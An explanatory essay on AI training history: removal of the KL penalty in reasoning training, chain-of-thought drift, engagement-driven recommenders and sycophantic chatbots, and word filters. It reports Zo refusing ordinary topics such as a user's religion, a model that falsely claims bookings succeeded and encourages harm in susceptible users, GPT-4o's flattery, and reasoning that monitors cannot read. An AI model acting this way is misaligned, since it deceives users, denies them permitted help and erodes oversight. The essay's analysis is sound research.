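Since 2024, developers have put much of their effort into training models on tasks where software can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming. The model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and earns a reward if the final answer is right. DeepSeek trained R1 this way with GRPO, an algorithm that included the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, removed the penalty.

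The stated reason for dropping the penalty is that RLHF aims to adjust behaviour without straying far from the initial model, whereas a model that learns long reasoning can move far from where it began, so the restriction "is not necessary". But the fact that a model moves far doesn't by itself make the move safe. The argument is stronger when combined with another choice in the recipe, which replaces the reward model with a rule that compares the final answer with the correct one. Such a rule is much harder to fool than a classifier of happy stories, and the penalty was there mainly to stop the model from fooling its reward model.

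DAPO scored 50% on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 47% for DeepSeek's comparable model, with half the training steps. Its results table shows the other changes added one at a time but includes no test of removing the penalty, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the removal. *UloRL* (2025) adopted the removal from DAPO. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports dropping the penalty because the reference copy did not fit in the memory of its two graphics processors. In all these recipes, the builders knew the practice and explained why they were dropping it, so the lesson counts as set aside.

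DeepSeek itself took a middle course. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), different subjects benefit from penalties of different strengths, and for mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can work best. The company also corrected its formula for estimating the divergence, because the old one could give huge weight to words that the tuned model had become very unlikely to produce, which made training unstable. Most developers of closed models don't publish their training recipes, so it is unknown how many of them have removed the penalty.

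Experiments on removing the KL penalty have produced different results, partly because they used different models and ran for different lengths of time. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing it made little difference on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles both images and text learned faster without the penalty and led for most of the run, but then declined while the version with the penalty kept improving. The version with the penalty also did better throughout on general tests outside reasoning. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty delays training collapse but lowers accuracy. In small experiments that trained models from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were rare. That term kept the model close to a recent snapshot of itself, not to an original model, so the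 result is more about stability than preserving earlier behaviour.

Tuning can also make a model's answers less varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward gives the same score to a model that always produces one correct answer and to a model that can produce many. With the KL penalty added, the best-scoring model multiplies the original probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the correct answers keep their original proportions. In practice this doesn't always work. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that models trained with the usual penalty and models trained without one both forgot earlier skills and became less likely to find a correct answer in several attempts.

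This may be because KL(q‖p) averages over what the tuned model still writes, so the penalty for dropping outputs is small. If the tuned model drops half of the original's output, measured by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.7, well below the 10 that Ziegler's team allowed. *The Choice of Divergence* therefore recommends divergences such as KL(p‖q), which averages over what the original would have written and penalizes such omissions heavily.

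### Reasoning that people can no longer read

A rule that checks only the final answer gives a model no reward for making its reasoning readable. This matters for safety because developers read a model's chain of thought to find out what it is trying to do. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that rewarding correct answers alone doesn't limit how far a model can drift from human language, whereas supervised training on example texts does. The paper reproduces a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning containing the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". It also cites a 2025 finding that deleting unreadable passages from models' reasoning made their answers considerably worse, so the models were apparently using those passages.

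Another of Sullivan and Koller's theorems appears to rule out a remedy, because it shows that for any cap on drift, a looser cap permits a higher reward. They conclude that keeping reasoning readable will reduce performance, but the proof supports a weaker claim. Their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, and it goes to infinity if a model stops giving wrong answers that people sometimes give. A model that reasoned in perfect English and was always right would therefore count as having drifted without limit. They reply that on problems too hard for people, typical human reasoning leads to wrong answers, so a model that kept the reasoning and got the answers right would have to be using the words in a new sense. But the model could instead favour the rare human arguments that work. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish how much a practical limit on drift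 would reduce performance.

The KL penalty would discourage garbled reasoning, since the original model would seldom write it, but a mild penalty may not be enough. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1 trained with GRPO, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A separate penalty for mixing made the text more readable but reduced performance somewhat. DeepSeek-V3.2 still has a reward for consistent language, which replaces one function of the KL penalty and leaves the model free to change in other ways. That reward would not detect a model that keeps to English but changes what the words refer to. In an example from Sullivan and Koller, a small model working on a school arithmetic problem wrote about the cost of a dog when the problem was about the cost of grooming it.

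## Optimising for engagement: from recommender systems to flattering chatbots

The KL penalty limits how far training for a reward can move a model, but someone still has to choose the reward. Social media companies had been making that choice for years before ChatGPT. They ranked posts and videos by how users were likely to respond, found that some of those responses were poor evidence of what users valued, and changed their formulas more than once. OpenAI had the same problem in April 2025, when it released a version of ChatGPT that was trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and flattered people.

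### How weights change a feed

A recommender ranks items by a weighted sum of the actions it predicts the user will take. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why platforms settle for counting such actions in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company may care about revenue, or about whether people are happy enough to come back, but it has no good way to measure how much one post at one moment contributes to either, whereas it learns immediately whether the user clicked.

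Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. In the first half of 2018, Facebook counted a like as 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare as 5, and a "significant" comment as 30, according to internal documents described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. A comment with five different words was long enough to count as significant. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers.

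For example, a family photo might have a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment, while a provocative political post might have chances of 5% and 4%. If both actions are worth one point, the photo scores 0.31 and the political post 0.09. With Facebook's weights, the photo scores 0.60 and the political post 1.25, so the political post ranks first even though users' tastes haven't changed.

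In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its weights. Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that Twitter kept them separate from the released code because they need frequent adjustment. Negative feedback, such as marking a tweet "not interested", counted heavily, so users could improve their own feeds. The system that X released in 2026 still uses a weighted sum.

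### YouTube's three measures

Until 2012 YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks, and some video makers responded with misleading titles and sexualised thumbnails. That year YouTube switched to watch time and told video makers that it now favoured videos that lengthened a person's whole viewing session, including the videos they watched next. It took longer viewing as a sign that people were "happier with the content they've found", and pointed out that this would also bring in more revenue.

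Views immediately fell by 20% and viewing time rose, as the company had intended. But Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company were complaining that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, and that YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time". Cristos Goodrow, who had spent more than a decade building the recommender, later admitted in a post for YouTube that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

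YouTube responded by surveying viewers after they watched a video. It asks them to rate the video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued" only if they give it four or five. Most viewers don't fill in a survey for every video, so a model predicts the missing ratings, and staff keep some real answers out of its training data to check its accuracy.

Surveys can detect regret but not every kind of harm. Goodrow gives the example of a viewer who reports being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For such cases, YouTube has human evaluators judge whether a sample of videos is misleading or potentially harmful. A classifier extends their judgements to the rest of the site, and the recommender demotes the videos that the classifier identifies. In 2019, YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. By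 its own figures, Americans then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

Such corrections need not reduce engagement. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Evidently, an action that predicts viewing in the next few minutes can be a poor predictor of viewing over a few months. The company's current position is that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value", as its director Beaupré put it in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. He gave the example of someone who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes.

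### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook also presented its 2018 change as a correction. Mark Zuckerberg cited research finding that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with friends, and predicted that time on the site would fall. Internal documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen show a second motive. Likes, comments and reshares had declined throughout 2017. Staff built the first version of the new measure in just over a month. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, but the internal note does not mention asking respondents what they thought of the posts themselves.

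The change succeeded by its own measure. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many said their feeds had become worse.

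Publishers and political parties adapted to the formula. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while the company's posts on animals and self-care spread poorly. One Polish party told Facebook that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India.

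Staff proposed several fixes. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts on the basis that they were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In earlier tests, this change had reduced false content. When the team asked to extend it, Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction measure, according to an employee's memo.

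The emoji weights changed more slowly. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017. It cut the angry face's weight to four in 2018. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* recounts that by 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that posts attracting angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. The company later reduced the weight to 1.5 and, in autumn 2020, to zero.

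### What the evidence supports

The Facebook documents are good evidence of what publishers and parties believed the formula rewarded, but weaker evidence of how much difference it made. The Polish figure is one party's estimate of its own conduct, and its members had a reason to blame the platform. So did BuzzFeed, which had lost 13% of its traffic. However, a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and sites. None of this measures whether users' beliefs changed.

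Research on YouTube gives less support to the popular idea that recommendations draw people towards extreme views. There are documented cases of people becoming radicalised on the site, but Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* points out that these don't establish how common this is or what caused it. Watch histories alone can't show whether recommendations are responsible, because they reflect both what the algorithm offered and what the user wanted.

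*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) compared bots that replayed real people's viewing with bots that followed only the recommendations, to separate the recommender's effect from users' own choices. On average, the bots that followed only recommendations ended up with less partisan videos. The experiment came after YouTube's 2019 changes, so it can't rule out that the earlier system steered people toward partisan videos, and viewing is only indirect evidence of belief.

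A measure of users' immediate reactions can diverge from what they prefer on reflection, and the people who supply the content will adapt to the measure. This lesson is narrower than "engagement radicalises people" and better supported. With a chatbot, the model that the company is training supplies the content, so the model adapts to the measure.

### XiaoIce and the length of a conversation

Microsoft's XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot that preceded Tay, had a target much like watch time. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes optimising it for conversation turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges before a user stops. CPS rose from 5 at launch in 2014 to 23 two years later, while conversations between people averaged 9 in the team's own study.

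A bot can raise its CPS by prolonging a chat with replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but few people come back after such replies. The designers therefore averaged CPS over one to six months, and they kept adding skills, such as weather reports, that shorten a conversation by answering the question. This made CPS a more careful measure than a count of clicks, but it still couldn't distinguish users who stayed because the chat helped from users who found it hard to leave.

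The longest recorded session with XiaoIce lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) presents long sessions like this one as proof of the chatbot's value in people's daily lives, the same inference that YouTube had drawn from watch time. Zhou and colleagues were more uneasy about long sessions. They imposed a break after 30 minutes to protect users' health, thought XiaoIce could suggest going to bed when someone started a long chat at 2 a.m., and warned that people might become addicted. Yet one of the conversations they present as a success begins with an exhausted user saying good night. XiaoIce replies "But I am not sleepy yet", and the two go on for more than 30 turns. By the end, XiaoIce has comforted her about a break-up, so the conversation could be judged as helpful or as harmful to her sleep.

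Staff used CPS to guide their choice of features, through what Zhou and colleagues call trial and error. They did not train the whole system to maximise it. Zhou and colleagues present CPS as their own proposal, and the comparison with the engagement measures of other information systems came from a later book, *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022). XiaoIce therefore brought a recommender's kind of objective into a chatbot, but there is no documented evidence that its developers borrowed it from any particular recommender.

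Rinna, the Japanese version of the chatbot XiaoIce, also carried advertising. It could send a grocery coupon when a conversation suggested that the user needed something, and Zhou and colleagues report that these coupons led to purchases more often than coupon markets or advertising campaigns did.

### A warning about changing the user

A system that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making people easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a system will do the second. They call an incentive "hidden" if the system doesn't act on it, and they found that changing the training method can make the system start acting on it, even when the measure of success stays the same.

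In one test, a program had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero. The best guess at the current step was zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other at the next step, so the program could accept a worse score now to make later predictions easier. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not do this. Programs trained with population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, often did when the population was large.

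The team then simulated a news site on which seeing an article made people more interested in its subject, and people who disliked what they saw tended to leave. With 20 copies of the recommender in each of 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy but also shifted users' interests further and faster. The simulation assumed that articles change people's interests, so it shows only that the training method can speed up that change. One remedy was to move the copies between environments so that none benefited from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site.

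Krueger and colleagues wrote that "the same issue can arise whenever human feedback is used in training", not only in recommenders. A company that tries several versions of a chatbot on the public and keeps the one users like best is also selecting versions by their effect on users, though the paper did not test that case.

Other researchers proposed better objectives for feeds. Narayanan lists two such proposals in the discussion guide to his essay on recommenders: *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Jonathan Stray and others, and *Bridging Systems*, by Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn. He also asks what technical, economic and political obstacles there are to using them on large platforms.

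### Training a language model on thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extended the warning to language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They cite Krueger's paper and argue that chatbot companies have much the same incentives as recommender companies to maximise user satisfaction. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used another language model to simulate the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down.

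| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error they couldn't see | Claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky first step | A pleasant experience after taking it | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme opinions |

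The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and even when only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded it. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them. It gave everyone else sound advice, so an average over all users would hide the harmful behaviour almost completely.

Two defences worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about the booking to more subtly talking users out of travelling. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

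Existing sycophancy tests mostly failed to detect the change. On two public benchmarks, the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original, and in the version with 2% susceptible users there was no difference. Adding safety examples improved the scores of therapy models that were still harmful. A good result on a general sycophancy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model treats every user honestly.

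The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers concede that the experiment on risky advice was unrealistic. The results therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in commercial products. The results also suggest that ratings from paid workers are somewhat safer to train on than feedback from users. A model usually has no information about the worker who will rate it, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person, whereas a user's messages reveal a great deal.

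### How approval can outweigh candour

A company that trains a chatbot on several rewards has to weight them, as a recommender does. Suppose that someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.80 on the company's main reward, which covers accuracy and usefulness, and has a 60% chance of a thumbs up. A flattering answer scores 0.50 on the main reward but has an 85% chance of a thumbs up. If w is the weight on approval, the total is

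total = (1 − w) · main reward + w · Pr(thumbs up)

The last column below assumes that the original model gave the two answers equally often and that a KL penalty with c = 0.1 restrained the tuning. All the numbers are invented.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Flattering share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 57% |
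| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 80% |

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds about 0.55, but it becomes much more common well before that. If people approve of flattering answers slightly more often than of other answers, and the main reward loses some of its weight, flattery becomes more common even if nobody rewards it on purpose.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

This is close to OpenAI's own explanation of what went wrong with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were then using every week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

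OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the effect worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't say how much weight each reward had, so outsiders can't tell how much the user ratings contributed.

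Before release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no specific test for sycophancy. It went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later described that as the wrong call.

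The trial could hardly have decided the matter, because it relied partly on thumbs ratings. The same kind of evidence had been used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. YouTube would have had the same problem if it had checked for clickbait by counting clicks.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try models early and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

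### Known, and outweighed

Researchers carried the warning over to language models. Williams and colleagues cited the work on recommenders and applied it to thumbs ratings five months before the GPT-4o update. Jan Leike, one of Krueger's two co-authors, later worked at OpenAI and helped write the InstructGPT paper. But he had left by 2025, and his time there doesn't prove that the staff who weighted the rewards had this problem in mind.

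OpenAI already knew about the danger without that link. It had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. Testers raised doubts, but the company released the model because users liked it. Because OpenAI stated that reason, the lesson counts as set aside in the decision to launch. Zuckerberg had also weighed a known risk against users' response when he set his condition for the reshare repair, and he too had put users' response first.

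The missing safeguards come close to being a forgotten lesson. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process and gave no reason for the delay. YouTube had long ago described publicly how it compared people's immediate behaviour with their later judgement. OpenAI admitted only to neglecting the longer term, which does not prove that it measured nothing similar. Neither of its accounts mentions recommender systems, so its turn to long-term satisfaction counts as a rediscovery.

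At least one other company still made engagement a goal after the episode. Ten weeks after the rollback, xAI's instructions to Grok included "keep it engaging", one of three lines that xAI later blamed for the chatbot's praise of Hitler. xAI set this goal through a prompt rather than a training reward.

OpenAI's planned remedy also has a limit that YouTube had already encountered. Measuring long-term satisfaction should reveal when people come to regret a chatbot's praise, but a user may be content for months with an assistant that confirms a false belief, as Goodrow's flat-earth viewer was with the videos. YouTube handled that case by letting human evaluators overrule the viewer. They could do so because videos are public and many people see the same one, whereas most chatbot replies are private and go to only one user.

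## Filtering words, outputs and training data

Since people can't check most of a chatbot's private replies, software has to do it. The simplest tool is a blocklist, which contains words that a system may not output. Developers later added toxicity classifiers, which score how likely people are to find a text abusive. They have also used both tools to filter training data, to keep a system from learning unwanted material.

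Language-model builders inherited these tools, and in one case reused the same word list. They also inherited the tools' main fault, which is that a filter strict enough to catch most abuse also removes a lot of harmless text, much of it by or about minorities.

### Lists for small bots

IBM filtered the output of its computer Watson and deleted some of what it had learned. Watson beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Around that time, according to *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of 'OMG'* (Lev-Ram, 2013), the researcher Eric Brown tried to teach it the Urban Dictionary, a website that defines slang. Watson couldn't tell polite words from swearing, and in one test it used "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher. Brown's team of 35 wrote a filter to stop the swearing and deleted the Urban Dictionary from Watson's memory. IBM could do without the slang because Watson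 was next going to help with diagnosis in hospitals.

Darius Kazemi, who ran several joke bots on Twitter, kept a file of words they shouldn't say and copied it from one bot to the next. In September 2013 he published the file as wordfilter, a package that any programmer could install. Kazemi (2013) explained in *New npm package for bot-makers* that he didn't want his bots to say anything he wouldn't say himself. The list therefore covered racist, sexist and ableist words but not "shit" or "fuck", which he had no problem with.

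Wordfilter rejects a text if it contains a listed word, even inside a longer word. Kazemi chose this rule because people kept coining new compound insults and he couldn't keep up. He accepted that it would also block "homogenous" and "Pakistan". This mattered little for his bots, because nobody was waiting for a particular tweet and the program could throw one away and make another.

A word list can't catch an insult made of ordinary words. Kazemi's bot @TwoHeadlines swapped the subjects of two news headlines, and about once in 200 jokes it put a male celebrity into a sentence about a woman's dress. *Transphobic joke detection* (Kazemi, 2015) describes a separate check for these jokes. The code takes the first word of each subject, looks up how often people with that name are male or female, and cancels the swap if one name is male and the other female. It once blocked swapping "Star Wars"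 for "Sean Combs" because Star is also a woman's name. Kazemi was content to lose ten potentially good jokes to prevent one that was definitely bad.

He also warned that the fix made sense only for this bot. Its jokes all had the same form, so one rule could catch most of the offensive ones, whereas free text has no fixed form for a rule to match.

### What the bot-makers said Microsoft had left out

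Two days after Tay's launch in March 2016, Sarah Jeong asked several of these hobbyists what had gone wrong. Her article, *How to Make a Bot That Isn't Racist*, appeared on Motherboard. *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes Kazemi's advice to run the bot a million times before launch, read as much of the output as possible and redesign the bot to remove whatever looked bad. Another bot-maker, who goes by thricedotted, said nobody should let an algorithm take in data they hadn't vetted "even a little bit", and accused Microsoft of putting in no safeguards.

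Parker Higgins said that keeping a bot from using slurs took "one more line" of code (Model View Culture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide*). Higgins had also given up a planned bot that would have drawn on old sheet music from the New York Public Library, because a lot of the music turned out to be extremely racist (Higgins, in *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard*).

Rob Dubbin's bot, Olivia Taters, had a filter and replied only to people who followed it, but it kept producing offensive remarks that the filter missed. When that happened, Dubbin adjusted the bot and deleted the tweets by hand. According to Boing Boing, he was astonished that anyone would let a bot tweet at Tay's rate, which made that kind of supervision impossible.

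Tay had some safeguards, since it gave canned answers on some subjects, but there is evidence that it had no list of slurs to block. Fortune had suggested this, and Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) note in *Let's Talk About Race* that Tay used racial slurs for black people. Wordfilter, which was built to block such slurs, had been public for two and a half years. If Tay had been a language model, the missing list would come close to a forgotten lesson, but Microsoft never published its filters, so the evidence that there was no list is incomplete.

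The word list would not have stopped Tay from denying the Holocaust, because its answer, "It was made up", contains no word that belongs on such a list. Reading samples before launch would have helped only if the bot behaved the same way afterward, but Microsoft had promised that Tay would change as people talked to it.

### Zo and the cost of blocking a subject

Microsoft was far stricter with Tay's successor, Zo, which refused to discuss whole subjects, including Jews, Arabs, Muslims, the Middle East and well-known American politicians. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* draws on more than a year of intermittent conversations with Zo. When the writer told Zo "I get bullied sometimes", it replied with sympathy and asked what had happened. When the writer added "for being Muslim", Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion.

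Certain words triggered Zo's blocks regardless of context. Zo brushed off the remark that a song had "played at my bar mitzvah" but gave a friendly reply to a mention of church on Sunday. If the user kept raising a blocked subject, Zo left the conversation. Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation. After Quartz's inquiry, Microsoft relaxed a few of the blocks, so that Zo first tried to change the subject when a message contained "Jews" or "Arabs".

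Word filtering hurt Zo's users more than it hurt readers of Kazemi's bots, because a user who wrote to Zo about being bullied was waiting for a reply, while nobody had asked for the jokes that @TwoHeadlines discarded. Because the blocked words named religions and peoples, Zo's refusals mainly affected members of those groups.

The blocks also failed to stop Zo from making offensive remarks. HotHardware's *Microsoft Zo Chatbot Goes Rogue With Offensive Speech* relayed a BuzzFeed report of these remarks. According to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*, Microsoft said it had corrected the errors, and this time it did not blame an organised campaign.

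Schlesinger and colleagues, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, recorded a failure of this kind in their own conversation with Zo. They told it about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian hip-hop group that draws on First Nations music, and asked for its opinion. Zo replied "Choctaw", the name of a Native American people from a different part of the continent. The reply was insulting only because of the conversation around it, since the word itself is harmless.

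In "Let's Talk About Race" (2018), Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor called the blocklist the default safeguard of 2017 and objected to what it cut out. Kazemi had counted "Pakistan" as one lost word, but they argued that a bot that can't say it makes a country and its diaspora invisible. They proposed collecting varied, respectful conversations about race and training chatbots on them. That would take much more work than a list, and they did not build such a chatbot to test whether it would behave better.

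### One list, from search suggestions to C4

The stock-photo company Shutterstock published *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), a file of words that it kept out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Staff picked the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company admitted that the answer varies between cultures and that it could only guess. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) counts 403 words in the version it used, including "sex" and "porn". An over-broad list does little damage for the original purpose, because customers can still type a word that isn't suggested.

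Seven years later, Google used the same list to filter web pages. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues needed clean English text to train T5, a family of transformers with up to 11 billion parameters, which they described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They took one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered it with a series of crude rules. One rule dropped pages containing a curly bracket, which usually meant computer code. Another dropped pages containing any word on Shutterstock's list. The resulting dataset, C4, contained about 750 gigabytes of text.

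The builders of a language model took the file itself from a recommender, but used it for a different purpose. Raffel and colleagues mention offensive language alongside placeholder text and source code as content unlikely to help with the tasks they were testing. They were cleaning data and do not present the rule as a safety measure.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without its word blocklist to see what the list had removed. The corpus grew from 365 million to 395 million pages and from 156 billion to 198 billion tokens, so the list had cut about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed.

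A rule that rejects a page for a single word is bound to hit long pages hardest. If a fraction p of all words is on the list and they fall at random, a page of n words survives with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one word in 10,000 is on the blocklist, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of being removed and a 5,000-word page has a 39% chance. Swear words cluster in real text, so these figures only illustrate the tendency for longer pages to be removed more often. Even so, a single use of "sex" is enough to remove a long medical or legal document.

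Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The team then used software to guess the dialect of each page and compared the removal rates:

| Dialect assigned to the page | Share of pages removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
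| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The software was trained to identify dialects from tweets and census data, so its dialect labels for web pages are rough. The gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason, but the list was not the main reason C4 has so little African American English. Pages in that dialect make up 0.07% of the finished dataset. If the list removed 42% of them, they would have made up only about 0.11% before it was applied.

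The team searched for 22 kinds of mention of identity groups, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured which coincided with removal more often than chance would predict. Pages with words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were the most likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several concerned same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore material the list was meant to catch, but losing a page about marriage law is serious if a model is supposed to answer questions about that subject.

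Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists on web data at all. They expected models trained on C4 to work worse for the groups affected by its blocklist, but they did not measure this.

Not all builders followed the advice. *Fietje* (2024), a Dutch language model, left out every document containing a word on its own list, including "zak", which can be an insult but also means "bag". The stated reason was that Fietje started from an already trained model, so the quality of the text mattered more than keeping all of it. Its builders planned to add automatic classification later.

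### Lists on language-model products

Word lists also carried over to filtering language models' outputs. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot checked both prompts and suggestions against a scrambled list of 1,170 words. NYU's *Banned* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues studied the list and found "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal" on it. Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were meant to spare the company embarrassment rather than protect users. The blocked subjects resemble Zo's, and Microsoft owns GitHub, but no document links the two lists. A programmer whose tool won't complete a line containing "liberal" also loses much less than a teenager whose companion chatbot won't talk about her religion.

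In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Willison (2024) lists five other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had invented claims. Many of the people named had complained of defamation. The AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter between the model and the user. The filter affected only the consumer apps, so developers using OpenAI's programming interface could still get the names. OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer" but kept other names blocked, as The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported.

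A blocklist suits this task better than it suited Zo's, because OpenAI wanted to keep a few exact names out of replies and could do so without retraining the model. But people share names, so the filter also stopped ChatGPT from discussing anyone else with a blocked name.

### From lists to toxicity classifiers

A classifier can in principle recognise abuse that contains no forbidden words and allow harmless uses of those words. The best-known example is Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 after working with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Jigsaw trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Programs send it a short text and receive a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion.

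Newspapers used the Perspective API to moderate their comment sections. It was free and fast, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

The classifier made some of the same mistakes as a word list. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that the classifier scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. A classifier learns which words tend to appear in abusive comments, so if "gay" appears mostly in insults in the training comments, the word raises the score. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) cites studies that found the same problem with African American English.

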